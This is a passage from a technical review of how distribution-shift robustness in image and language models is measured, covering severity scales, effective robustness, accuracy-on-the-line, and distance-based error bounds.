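where X(s) is the image at scale s. A histogram of failure points shows where a network breaks down. Under snow, the number of failures rose gradually with the scale. Under the cartoon style, many images failed at about 1.5. ImageNet has a class called "comic book", and Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the networks started choosing it.

They tested more than 40 classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and networks pretrained without labels. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and CLIP at each scale, averaged over the 14 shifts. Unlike CLIP, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

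| Scale | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 90% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87% | 88% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 81% |

CLIP comes last of the three up to scale 1 and first from scale 2, so a benchmark with only mild or only strong shifts would give the wrong ranking for the rest of the range. Rankings by lost accuracy can also change with scale. Under the painting style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other architectures at a low scale and more at high ones, but under the cartoon style the order was the same at every scale.

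CLIP's lead at the high scales should be treated with some caution, because Dünkel and colleagues used the features of CLIP and DINOv2, another network in the comparison, to discard generated images that no longer showed the right object. They avoided filters trained on ImageNet so as not to favour ImageNet classifiers, but their filter may have favoured CLIP and DINOv2 by removing images that were difficult for these two networks.

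### Whether robustness at one severity carries over to the next

One or two points would be enough to determine a robustness curve if all curves had the same shape. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, tested whether they do, using handwritten digits with ten levels of added noise. Each level raises the noise's standard deviation by 0.08, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The team trained networks on clean digits and the first noise level, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to improve robustness. For each method, they picked the three networks, out of 20, that did best at level 4.

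| Network and training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

Mixup trains on blends of two images, and spectral decoupling penalises large outputs. The versions of ResNet-50 trained with these two methods perform almost equally at level 4 but differ by 22 points at level 6. A developer with data only up to level 4 would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

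The visualisations suggest why the ordinarily trained network's accuracy holds up for a while and then collapses as noise increases. It relied on small local details of the digits, which predict the digit very well until the noise obscures them, while a more robust network relied on the digits' overall shape.

Robustness at high severity doesn't guarantee robustness at low severity either. Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits also did well at the noise levels in between. But training on upright and strongly rotated digits could reduce accuracy at slight rotations. With photographs altered to look as if taken in the dark, adding only the darkest images to the training set reduced accuracy on mildly darkened photographs and even on unaltered ones.

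These results show that drawing a line between two tested severities, or beyond the last one, relies on an assumption about the network. They come from small images and artificial shifts, and they do not show how often real shifts have such a breaking point.

*StaDRe and StaDRo* (Akram, Ambekar and colleagues, 2022) tests recurrent networks that forecast share prices. It splits the later data into short periods and computes, for each one, the forecasting error and the Wasserstein distance between its prices and those in the training data. It then fits a quadratic curve of error against distance. The user sets the largest acceptable error and reads the corresponding distance off the curve. The method, StaDRo, counts the network as robust for a new period if the period is within that distance of the training data.

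For Google shares, an error limit of 500 corresponded to a distance of about 1,630. The last period within that distance, at 1,331, had an error of 284, and the first one beyond it, at 1,739, had an error of 620. For JP Morgan, all ten periods within the corresponding distance met its error limit and all three beyond that distance exceeded the limit, but the errors did not rise steadily. One period at distance 67 had an error of 7.2, and another at 79 had an error of 3.3. The periods come from the same validation data as the curve, so the agreement shows mainly that the curve fits those data. The distance describes the path that prices happened to take. A different change in prices could cause the same error at a much smaller distance, so the distance is not a stability in the sense of Namkoong and colleagues.

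### Slopes and averages depend on the axis

Measuring distance in different units, such as brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, changes every slope by the same factor and doesn't affect comparisons between networks. A nonlinear change of scale also changes the shape of the curve. If accuracy falls in a straight line with a distance t, then plotted against t² it falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Neither axis is more correct, and the literature uses both Hellinger distance and its square.

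Li, Hong and colleagues therefore treat degrees of shift only as an order, so any numbers that rise with the shift can represent them. An order is enough to show that accuracy falls, that two networks swap ranks, or which images come before a breaking point, but not that the fall is linear or that one part of the curve is steeper than another. The near-straight lines in *Control+Shift* are thus a finding about nearest-neighbour distance, calculated with one particular distance between images.

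Slopes from different image sizes are not comparable either. The same change to every pixel gives a Euclidean distance twice as large on a 64 × 64 image as on a 32 × 32 image, so the same loss of accuracy gives half the slope.

The spacing of the levels also affects any average over them. Suppose network A scores 90%, 88% and 40% at three severities, and network B scores 80%, 76% and 68%. B has the higher average, 74.7% against 72.7%. If the benchmark adds a level between the first two, where A scores 89% and B scores 78%, A has the higher average, 76.8% against 75.5%.

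Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, found such reversals in ImageNet-C. They replaced its levels with an estimate of the fraction of an image's visual information that the corruption destroys, from 0 to 1, and measured the area under the accuracy curve over the whole range. The five levels of ImageNet-C cover only 33% to 59% of this range, depending on the corruption, and for Gaussian noise they miss almost all of the milder half. Under Gaussian noise, one network beat another on ImageNet-C but did worse over the full range.

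*SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C, the highest severity, because the corruption often hides the object. An error at that level may be weak evidence of how well a network recognises objects.

Comparing severity across different corruptions is even harder. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, note that the same severity level is not equally difficult for every corruption. They measured how much each corruption changes ImageNet pictures, using two standard measures of similarity to the original, and tested classifiers that work through a layer of named concepts. In the table, higher values of both measures mean a smaller change, and the accuracies are for one classifier with 70% accuracy on clean images.

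| Corruption | Pixel similarity (PSNR) | Structural similarity (SSIM) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, level 1 | 14.4 | 0.64 | 56% |
| Gaussian noise, level 4 | 15.8 | 0.24 | 15% |
| JPEG compression, level 5 | 24.7 | 0.71 | 24% |

By both measures, the strongest JPEG compression changes the images less than the lightest fog, but it reduces the classifier's accuracy far more. Rescaling either axis therefore cannot put the two corruptions on a single falling curve. The levels of a single corruption can also be uneven. On CIFAR-10, levels 3 and 4 of motion blur had the same accuracy and the same values on both similarity measures. *CrowdCC* (2026) tests networks that count people in crowds. Going from the lightest to the heaviest of its three settings raised the relative performance loss from 18% to 182% for blur in the distance, but by much less for several other corruptions.

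Shen and colleagues' information scale is one attempt to measure different shifts by a common distance. People recognised objects about equally well under several kinds of noise when the loss of information was the same. Networks also did similarly well under Gaussian and uniform noise up to about 0.8 on the scale, but beyond that they did better under uniform noise. The scale applies only to changes in pixel values, so it cannot measure a rotation or a change of country.

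Even a well-ordered severity scale may have no known relation to the conditions in which people will use the network. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of systems that look for missing people in aerial photographs, checks that a measurable property of the image changes steadily with severity, but it does not match any severity level to a real event. An operator needs severity expressed in metres of visibility to know when to switch off a detector.

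### Artefacts in generated images

An accuracy curve over generated images may partly measure the generator's flaws. Dünkel and colleagues checked for this in several ways. One was to adjust the generator's representation of each class to resemble ImageNet, since generated pictures differ from photographs even at scale zero. This reduced the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the difference between the two sets of images, from 33.8 to 27.1 and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the unshifted pictures from 68% to 74%.

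Second, a strong shift can change an image of a fox so much that it no longer shows a fox. On images labelled by people, the benchmark's filter caught 88% of these cases and wrongly discarded 12% of the good images. An earlier filter caught 90% but discarded 36% of the good images, many of which were merely hard. People checked 300 images from the finished benchmark and judged that three showed the wrong object.

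Third, they compared generated weather with real photographs from OOD-CV. A ResNet-50 trained on its ordinary photographs scored 70% on real snow, 66% on rain and 63% on fog, although there were only 24 photographs of fog. On generated weather, its accuracy stayed at about 95% up to scale 1.5 and then fell, but remained above its accuracy on the real weather photographs. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality and size. Training on the generated images also raised accuracy on a separate set of real drawings, sculptures and other renditions from 27% to 38%. The generated images therefore contain something useful about real shifts, but this does not validate the scale.

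The scale is an imperfect control, since raising it by 0.5 increased the measured presence of the shift in only 73% of cases. People could clearly identify the shift in 24% of images at scale 1 and in 84% at scale 2.5, which may be why most networks lost so little accuracy at scale 1. The generator's training data also link weather to other features of a scene, so those features may be what causes a network to fail on snowy images.

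Friedman and Chowers relied mainly on looking at the images. They mostly left out the widest truncation setting for ImageNet because it produced strong artefacts. Their best evidence that objects stayed recognisable under the overlap shift is that the ResNet-20 trained on the whole noise space lost no accuracy. But that network could also learn to ignore any artefacts in the shifted images, while the networks trained on one region were not exposed to them until the test.

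## Robustness as accuracy beyond what held-out accuracy predicts

Ordinary photographs from a new place or a later year lack the artefacts of generated images, but they have no severity setting, and there is no agreed way to measure how far they are from the training distribution. An evaluator can instead test many models on the same shifted data without measuring the shift. A model then counts as robust if it is more accurate on that data than other models with the same held-out accuracy.

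### A second test set for ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether a decade of tuning models on the same test images had inflated the models' scores. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected pictures uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals. Paid workers viewed these in grids of 48 and selected the ones that showed a given class. The team then drew ten pictures per class, 10,000 in all, to match the rate at which workers selected the original images.

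Every model lost accuracy on the new set, ImageNetV2, usually between 11 and 14 percentage points. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, chance cannot explain losses of this size. Tuning to the old test images is also an unlikely explanation. It should have flattered the newest models most, so they should have lost the most on new images, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line describes the relation well:

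$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{old}}-20.2\%.$$

For AlexNet the line predicts 42.5%, and for the best model 71.8%.

Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images probably come from a slightly different distribution, although they tried hard to avoid this. They could not describe the difference, and they point out that nobody has precisely defined either distribution. They did find that how they picked the final images from the candidates mattered a great deal.

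| Rule for picking images | Average share of workers who selected the image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Only images that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most selected images of each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website. The average for the original images was 71%, so the first set is the closest to them on the one property the team could measure. Yet accuracy fell the most on that set.

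To illustrate how a straight line could arise, Recht and colleagues give every image a difficulty τ and every model a skill s. The model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

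$$\Phi\!\Big(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\Big).$$

The inverse of Φ, known as the probit transformation, turns accuracy into a linear function of s. Models' transformed accuracies on any two test sets therefore lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. Suppose σ is 1 for both sets and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5. A model with skill 1 falls from 76.0% to 63.8%, and one with skill 2 falls from 92.1% to 85.6%. The stronger model loses fewer percentage points, although the images became harder by the same amount for both.

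### Effective and relative robustness

If better models lose less accuracy under distribution shift anyway, a small loss is weak evidence that a particular training method made a model robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) gives the example of two models, one that falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still one point more accurate on the shifted data, but it lost 14 points and the first lost 5.

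Their measure, effective robustness, compares each model with the accuracy one would expect from its standard score:

$$ER(f)=\text{acc}_Q(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_P(f)\big),\qquad \operatorname{logit}\beta(x)=w\operatorname{logit}(x)+b.$$

Here logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), which stretches the ends of the accuracy scale much as the probit does. The evaluator finds w and b by fitting a line to standard models, whose developers took no special steps to make them robust. If the baseline β were the ImageNetV2 line above, it would predict 68.6% for the first model in the example and 79.7% for the second, so their effective robustness would be +6.4 and −3.7 points.

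A high value does not make a model useful. Suppose a new training method turned the second model into the first. Effective robustness would rise by about ten points, but accuracy would fall on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy of the model with the new method minus that of the same model without it:

$$RR(f')=\text{acc}_Q(f')-\text{acc}_Q(f).$$

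In this case it is −1 point. They argue that a worthwhile method should improve both measures.

### The evidence in 2020

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard models, 86 intended to be robust, and 30 trained on substantially more data than ImageNet provides. Most of the conditions were synthetic shifts, which alter existing images with noise, blur or adversarial perturbations, for example. Seven were natural shifts, which use unmodified images. Four of the seven used separately collected data, and on these, a model's accuracy on the standard test set predicted its accuracy under the shift well.

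| Shifted test set | Contents | r² of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | single video frames | 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust | single frames from YouTube videos | 0.83 |

An r² of 1 means all the standard models lie exactly on the line. Taori and colleagues suggest that the fit for YTBB-Robust is looser because its categories do not match ImageNet's well.

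Most robustness methods of the time gave little or no effective robustness on these four sets. The main exception was training on more data, which gave small gains. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, several networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5, and one trained with Google's 300 million internal images gained 1.1. Another network trained on the same Google images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. In the best case, extra data reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Training on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second, lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so the number of images from a given source did not seem to affect it.

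Robustness to synthetic shifts was a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to image corruptions such as noise, blur and fog had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. These correlations concern averages over many corruptions. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better, but training on those corruptions did not produce natural robustness.

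Adversarial training improved effective robustness on a task that resembles an attack. In one version of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the standard score comes from one frame of each video, and the shifted score comes from the worst frame in a 20-frame neighbourhood. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on this test, so they did better than other networks with similarly low standard accuracy. But their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, which means ordinary networks classified the worst frames more accurately.

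The pattern had exceptions. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. On ImageNet-A, the trend line bent at ResNet-50's accuracy, because the dataset's makers kept only images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, while among stronger models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

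### CLIP in 2021

This changed within a year, when *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. CLIP can classify pictures "zero-shot", without training on a test's labelled examples, by choosing the class name that best fits the picture. On natural shifts, zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), by Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, reports that most ImageNet models lose 12 points on ImageNetV2 while CLIP loses 6, and attributes the difference almost entirely to CLIP's more diverse training data.

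Adapting CLIP to ImageNet removed much of the advantage. Fitting a simple classifier to its features on the ImageNet training set raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but its average accuracy under shift fell slightly. The classifier helped mainly on pictures collected in the same way as ImageNet's. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet.

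CLIP's advantage is also specific to certain shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP had higher effective robustness on natural shifts but generally did no better than standard models on the other kinds it tested. The link between synthetic and natural robustness is therefore weak in CLIP too, as Taori and colleagues had found in earlier networks.

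### When accuracy lies on a line

All these scores depend on held-out accuracy predicting shifted accuracy well enough to provide a baseline. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested this with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks. After a probit transformation, a linear fit between held-out and shifted accuracy had an R² of 0.997 for CIFAR-10 and a later reproduction of it, and 0.984 for satellite images from 2002–2013 and images from 2016–2018. Changing a network's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it only along this line.

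Bounds based on total variation and similar distances do not explain this regularity. They make shifted accuracy predictable only when the distance is small, in which case it nearly equals held-out accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that shifted accuracy was well below held-out accuracy but still highly predictable.

They offer a simple model of how this can happen. Take two classes whose examples form round Gaussian clouds with standard deviation σ, and a linear classifier whose boundary is at a distance m from each centre. Its accuracy is Φ(m/σ). Now let the shift move the centres closer together by a factor α, widen the clouds by a factor γ, and push all the examples some way in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary, so the push hardly matters. The new accuracy is about Φ(αm/(γσ)), which gives

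$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q)\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P).$$

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, accuracy falls from 95% to 87.5% for one classifier and from 80% to 72.2% for another. Both points lie on the same transformed line, regardless of how the classifiers were produced.

The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. An attacker who knows the classifier can choose the direction that reduces accuracy most, so two networks with equal held-out accuracy can have very different adversarial accuracy. If a model is trained on other data that contain information about the direction of the shift, it can learn to ignore that direction and be more accurate under the shift than its held-out accuracy predicts.

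The line also fails on some ordinary shifts. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, and models have to detect tumours in images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. A fitted line predicts very little here, so effective robustness has no useful baseline. With Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images, which is consistent with the Gaussian model.

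Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions under which models with higher held-out accuracy do worse on shifted data. One experiment used coloured digits, where colour was a spurious feature, meaning that it predicted the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. They gave some training digits the wrong label and trained networks to fit every label, including the wrong ones. Held-out and shifted accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, shifted accuracy fell as held-out accuracy rose.

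Their explanation is that the network memorises wrong labels by relying on features irrelevant to the task. This may do little harm on held-out data, but a shift that changes those features causes errors. A larger training set with the same proportion of wrong labels has more wrong labels to memorise. Consistent with this explanation, more data raised held-out accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data in a simulation with linear classifiers.

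An experiment with more than 400 networks on satellite images gave the same reversal. The region of the world was the spurious feature, and the label noise had a probability of 0.5, which is a severe test. The reversal required both. Without label noise, the accuracies rose together despite the spurious feature. They also rose together, though less closely, when training with label noise stopped before the networks had memorised it.

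Spurious features can also make the relationship between accuracies nonlinear. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compared accuracies on different subgroups of the data and found a moon-shaped pattern. Such failures may be more common than benchmark results indicate. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many benchmarks show a line because they leave out the shifts in which a spurious feature becomes harmful.

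A line fitted to a whole test set can also hide the opposite relation within part of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used an optimisation method to search shifted test sets for subsets where the positive relation between held-out and shifted accuracy does not hold. MIT LIDS's summary of the work, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at another, although their average there was high. A search of this kind will tend to find some unfavourable subset in any large test set, but these subsets were semantically coherent, so a user could meet such a group in practice.

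### The choice of reference test

Effective robustness is measured relative to held-out accuracy, but models trained on different data have different held-out sets. Suppose network A is trained on ImageNet and network B on captioned web photographs. A scores 75% on held-out ImageNet images and 50% on held-out web photographs, B scores 65% and 60%, and both score 55% on sketches. B looks more robust if ImageNet is the reference, because it matches A on sketches despite scoring lower on ImageNet. If the web photographs are the reference, A looks more robust because it has the lower score on those.

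*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports this reversal in real networks. It compares models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a set of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line when the reference was ImageNet, and mostly below it when the reference was held-out YFCC images. A model tends to look robust when the reference comes from another model's training data, because its low score on that reference lowers its predicted accuracy on the shifted test.

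Their solution is to predict the shifted accuracy from both held-out accuracies, x and y, which replaces the line with a plane:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y)=w_1\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_2\operatorname{logit}(y)+b.$$

Over four shifted test sets, the average effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.6 points to 0.8. For CLIP models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, it fell from 6.0 points to 0.0. The predictions also became much more accurate, with R² on ImageNet-R rising from 0.216 to 0.982 for models trained on ImageNet, LAION or a mixture of the two. Ready-made CLIP models trained on LAION, which were not used to fit the plane, still did 7.5 points better than predicted on ImageNet-R, down from 39.8.

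*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) keeps ImageNet as the reference and concludes that most zero-shot CLIP models are significantly more robust than supervised ones, but that CLIP models trained only on captioned ImageNet pictures are not. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Shi and colleagues remove the benefit of different training data from the score to compare training methods, and they find little difference between the methods. Someone who needs a classifier for sketches can still get a better one by choosing CLIP, whether its advantage comes from its method or its data.

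The two-reference score requires evaluators to know what each model was trained on, which companies often keep private. The score is also ambiguous for models that developers have altered after training, for example by averaging the weights of two networks.

### Robustness and competence

If held-out accuracy predicts shifted accuracy almost perfectly, robustness may not be a separate property. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue for a version of this view in language models in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six data sets and asked each question in 24 ways, by rewording the prompt, changing its worked examples, adding random characters or varying the randomness of the output. They counted a model as robust on a question if all 24 answers agreed.

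Performance explained 92.4% of the variance in this consistency. On film reviews, where the models scored 95% to 97%, they answered 81% to 94% of the questions consistently. High accuracy alone would produce much less consistency, since a model with an independent 96% chance of success on each version of a question would get all 24 versions right only 38% of the time. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues infer that models become consistent on a task as they master it, and that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

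The 92.4% comes from pooling data sets that range from film reviews to graduate-level science, so differences in difficulty between them probably account for much of it. Within a single data set, models with similar performance can differ widely in consistency. On BoolQ, the yes-or-no questions mentioned earlier, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in performance, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. The study also left out closed models. More importantly for distributional robustness, it tested whether answers stay the same when the wording changes, but did not measure how far the questions are from the training data.

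Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked whether a model that does unexpectedly well on one shifted test also does so on others. They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At many points during training they measured accuracy on held-out data and on seven other collections of sentence pairs. For each collection d and each point in time t, they computed the part of the accuracy that the held-out accuracy did not predict,

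$$e^{d}_t=\text{acc}^{d}_t-f^{d}\big(\text{acc}^{\text{held-out}}_t\big),$$

where f^d is a curve fitted to the model's own results. This is effective robustness with earlier and later versions of one model in place of a population of models. They then correlated these remainders between each pair of collections.

Some of the correlations were strongly positive, but others were negative, and the same two collections could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. If robustness were a single trait, most of the correlations would be positive. Larger models did not show a clearer pattern. Held-out accuracy therefore did not fully explain accuracy on these collections, but the remaining variation did not show a general robustness either. Some of the inconsistency may be noise, because accuracy on several of the collections was close to chance. The largest OPT model,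 for instance, scored 86.0% on one collection and 49.7% on another where guessing gives 50%. The study covers only one task and models with at most 32 billion parameters.

### A score without a distance

Comparing models in this way allows evaluators to use real photographs and often gives precise predictions, but it doesn't measure how far the test data are from the training data, because the formula for effective robustness contains only accuracies. In Recht and colleagues' illustration, the line relating accuracy on two test sets depends only on the mean and spread of image difficulty. A set of difficult but ordinary photographs could therefore produce the same line as a set of sketches, although the sketches are much farther from the training images by most distance measures.

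Knowing that a model has an effective robustness of five points on both ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet is not enough to predict its accuracy on a third test set twice as far from the training distribution, because neither of the first two has a measured distance. Unlike a certificate, effective robustness also gives no guarantee for untested distributions.

Effective robustness also depends on the other models in the comparison. A typical ImageNet model has an effective robustness of zero on ImageNetV2, even though its accuracy drops by about 12 points there. If CLIP-like models became the baseline, the effective robustness of today's CLIP models would fall towards zero without any change in their accuracy.

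For models with different training data, the method of Shi and colleagues assumes that the two reference sets are closer to each other than to the shifted test set. They consider this plausible for ordinary web photographs and sketches, but do not measure the distances. They also note that, for a model trained on a large part of the web, it is unclear whether the usual shifted test sets are still shifted.

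## Whether distance predicts the loss of performance

Knowing how far data lie from the training distribution helps a developer only if that distance is related to performance. A certificate gives only an upper bound on the loss, but a hospital that wants to use an X-ray classifier needs to know how accurate it will be on its own patients. The hospital usually has their images long before their confirmed diagnoses.

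### A bound for a class of classifiers

The best theoretical case for distance is a bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns yes-or-no classification. Let 𝓗 be the set of classifiers that a developer might end up with, such as all linear ones. Every classifier h in 𝓗 satisfies

$$R_Q(h)\;\le\;R_P(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H}(P,Q)+J,$$

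where

$$d_{\mathcal H}(P,Q)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|P(h\neq h')-Q(h\neq h')\big|,\qquad J=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\big[R_P(h)+R_Q(h)\big].$$

R_P(h) is the error on the training distribution. The divergence d depends only on the inputs. Half of d is the largest change, from P to Q, in how often two classifiers in 𝓗 disagree. This quantity never exceeds the total variation distance, and it is often much smaller because it leaves out differences between P and Q that don't affect how often any two classifiers in 𝓗 disagree. J is the joint error, the lowest sum of errors on P and Q that a single classifier in 𝓗 can achieve. It is large when the labeling rules in P and Q differ so much that no classifier in 𝓗 has low error on both.

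To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves the joint error. On Q, h is wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on Q is at most ½d higher than on P. On P, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on P is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

Total variation cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, but a developer can approximate the divergence by training a classifier to tell unlabelled examples of P from unlabelled examples of Q. If the classifier has error e, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews. They trained other classifiers to tell favourable reviews of books, DVDs, electronics or kitchenware from unfavourable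 ones, then tested them on reviews of clothing. Error on clothing was higher for classifiers trained on more distant product types.

The numbers were useless as predictions. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of a coin toss. The full theorem also adds a term for sampling error, which depends on how rich the set of classifiers is. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each type and their linear classifiers, that term is about 9.7, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues say they had far too little data for a meaningful bound, and use the bound only to show how error varies with distance and sample size.

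The other problem, which more data would not solve, is that a correct upper limit does not show how far below it the error lies. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives examples of this. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and each classifier answers "yes" below some threshold and "no" above it. The training inputs are spread evenly, and the right answer is "yes" except between 0.7 and 0.9. The best threshold is then 0.7, which gives 10% error. In use, all the inputs lie above 0.9, where this classifier always answers "no". Its error is 100% if the right answer there is still "yes", and zero if the right answer has changed to "no". Half the divergence is 0.9 in both cases, because the inputs are the same. The bound allows an error of 120% in the first case and 110% in the second.

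A classifier can also fail almost completely at a tiny distance. Suppose the 50 training inputs are at 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99, all with the answer "no", and the 50 test inputs are at 0.00, 0.02 and so on up to 0.98, all with the answer "yes". The shares of training and test inputs in any interval differ by at most 0.02, so half the divergence is only 0.02. Yet a classifier that answers "yes" only inside one interval and fits the training data perfectly gets at least 98% of the test data wrong. The bound still holds because the joint error is 0.98.

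The bound depends on the joint error, which can't be estimated without labels from Q. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough of these labels would not need a classifier trained elsewhere. For the reviews, they assume that the joint error is negligible because words of praise are much the same for books and clothes. *Impossibility Theorems* proves that some such assumption is unavoidable. Even if the divergence is small and the labelling rule is the same under both distributions, no learning algorithm can guarantee a low error without labelled test data.

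### Predicting lost accuracy on ImageNet

Distance may predict the loss of performance better under real shifts than in these constructions. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether distances predict how much accuracy ImageNet classifiers lose. It computed the distances on each network's features, the values in its next-to-last layer, rather than on pixels.

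Fréchet distance compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the two sets of features. Its usual form is

$$\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2(\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\big).$$

Guillory and colleagues used a simple version of maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between the two means, ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖. If a single feature has mean 0 in both sets but its standard deviation rises from 1 to 2, the maximum mean discrepancy is 0 and the Fréchet distance is 1. They also trained linear discriminators, as Ben-David and colleagues had, and scored them by the formula 2(1 − 2e) and by AUC, the chance that the discriminator ranks a random shifted image above a random unshifted one. In a further method that used no distance between the two sets, they trained a linear model to recognise whether an image had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and took poor performance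 at this as a sign that the network would also perform poorly at its main task.

The alternative to distance was the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen class. Suppose a network has 76% accuracy and 80% average confidence on ImageNet, and 65% average confidence on sketches. The difference of confidences is 15 points, and subtracting it from the ImageNet accuracy predicts 61% accuracy on sketches. Using the 65% confidence directly as the prediction would ignore that the network is already overconfident by four points on ImageNet.

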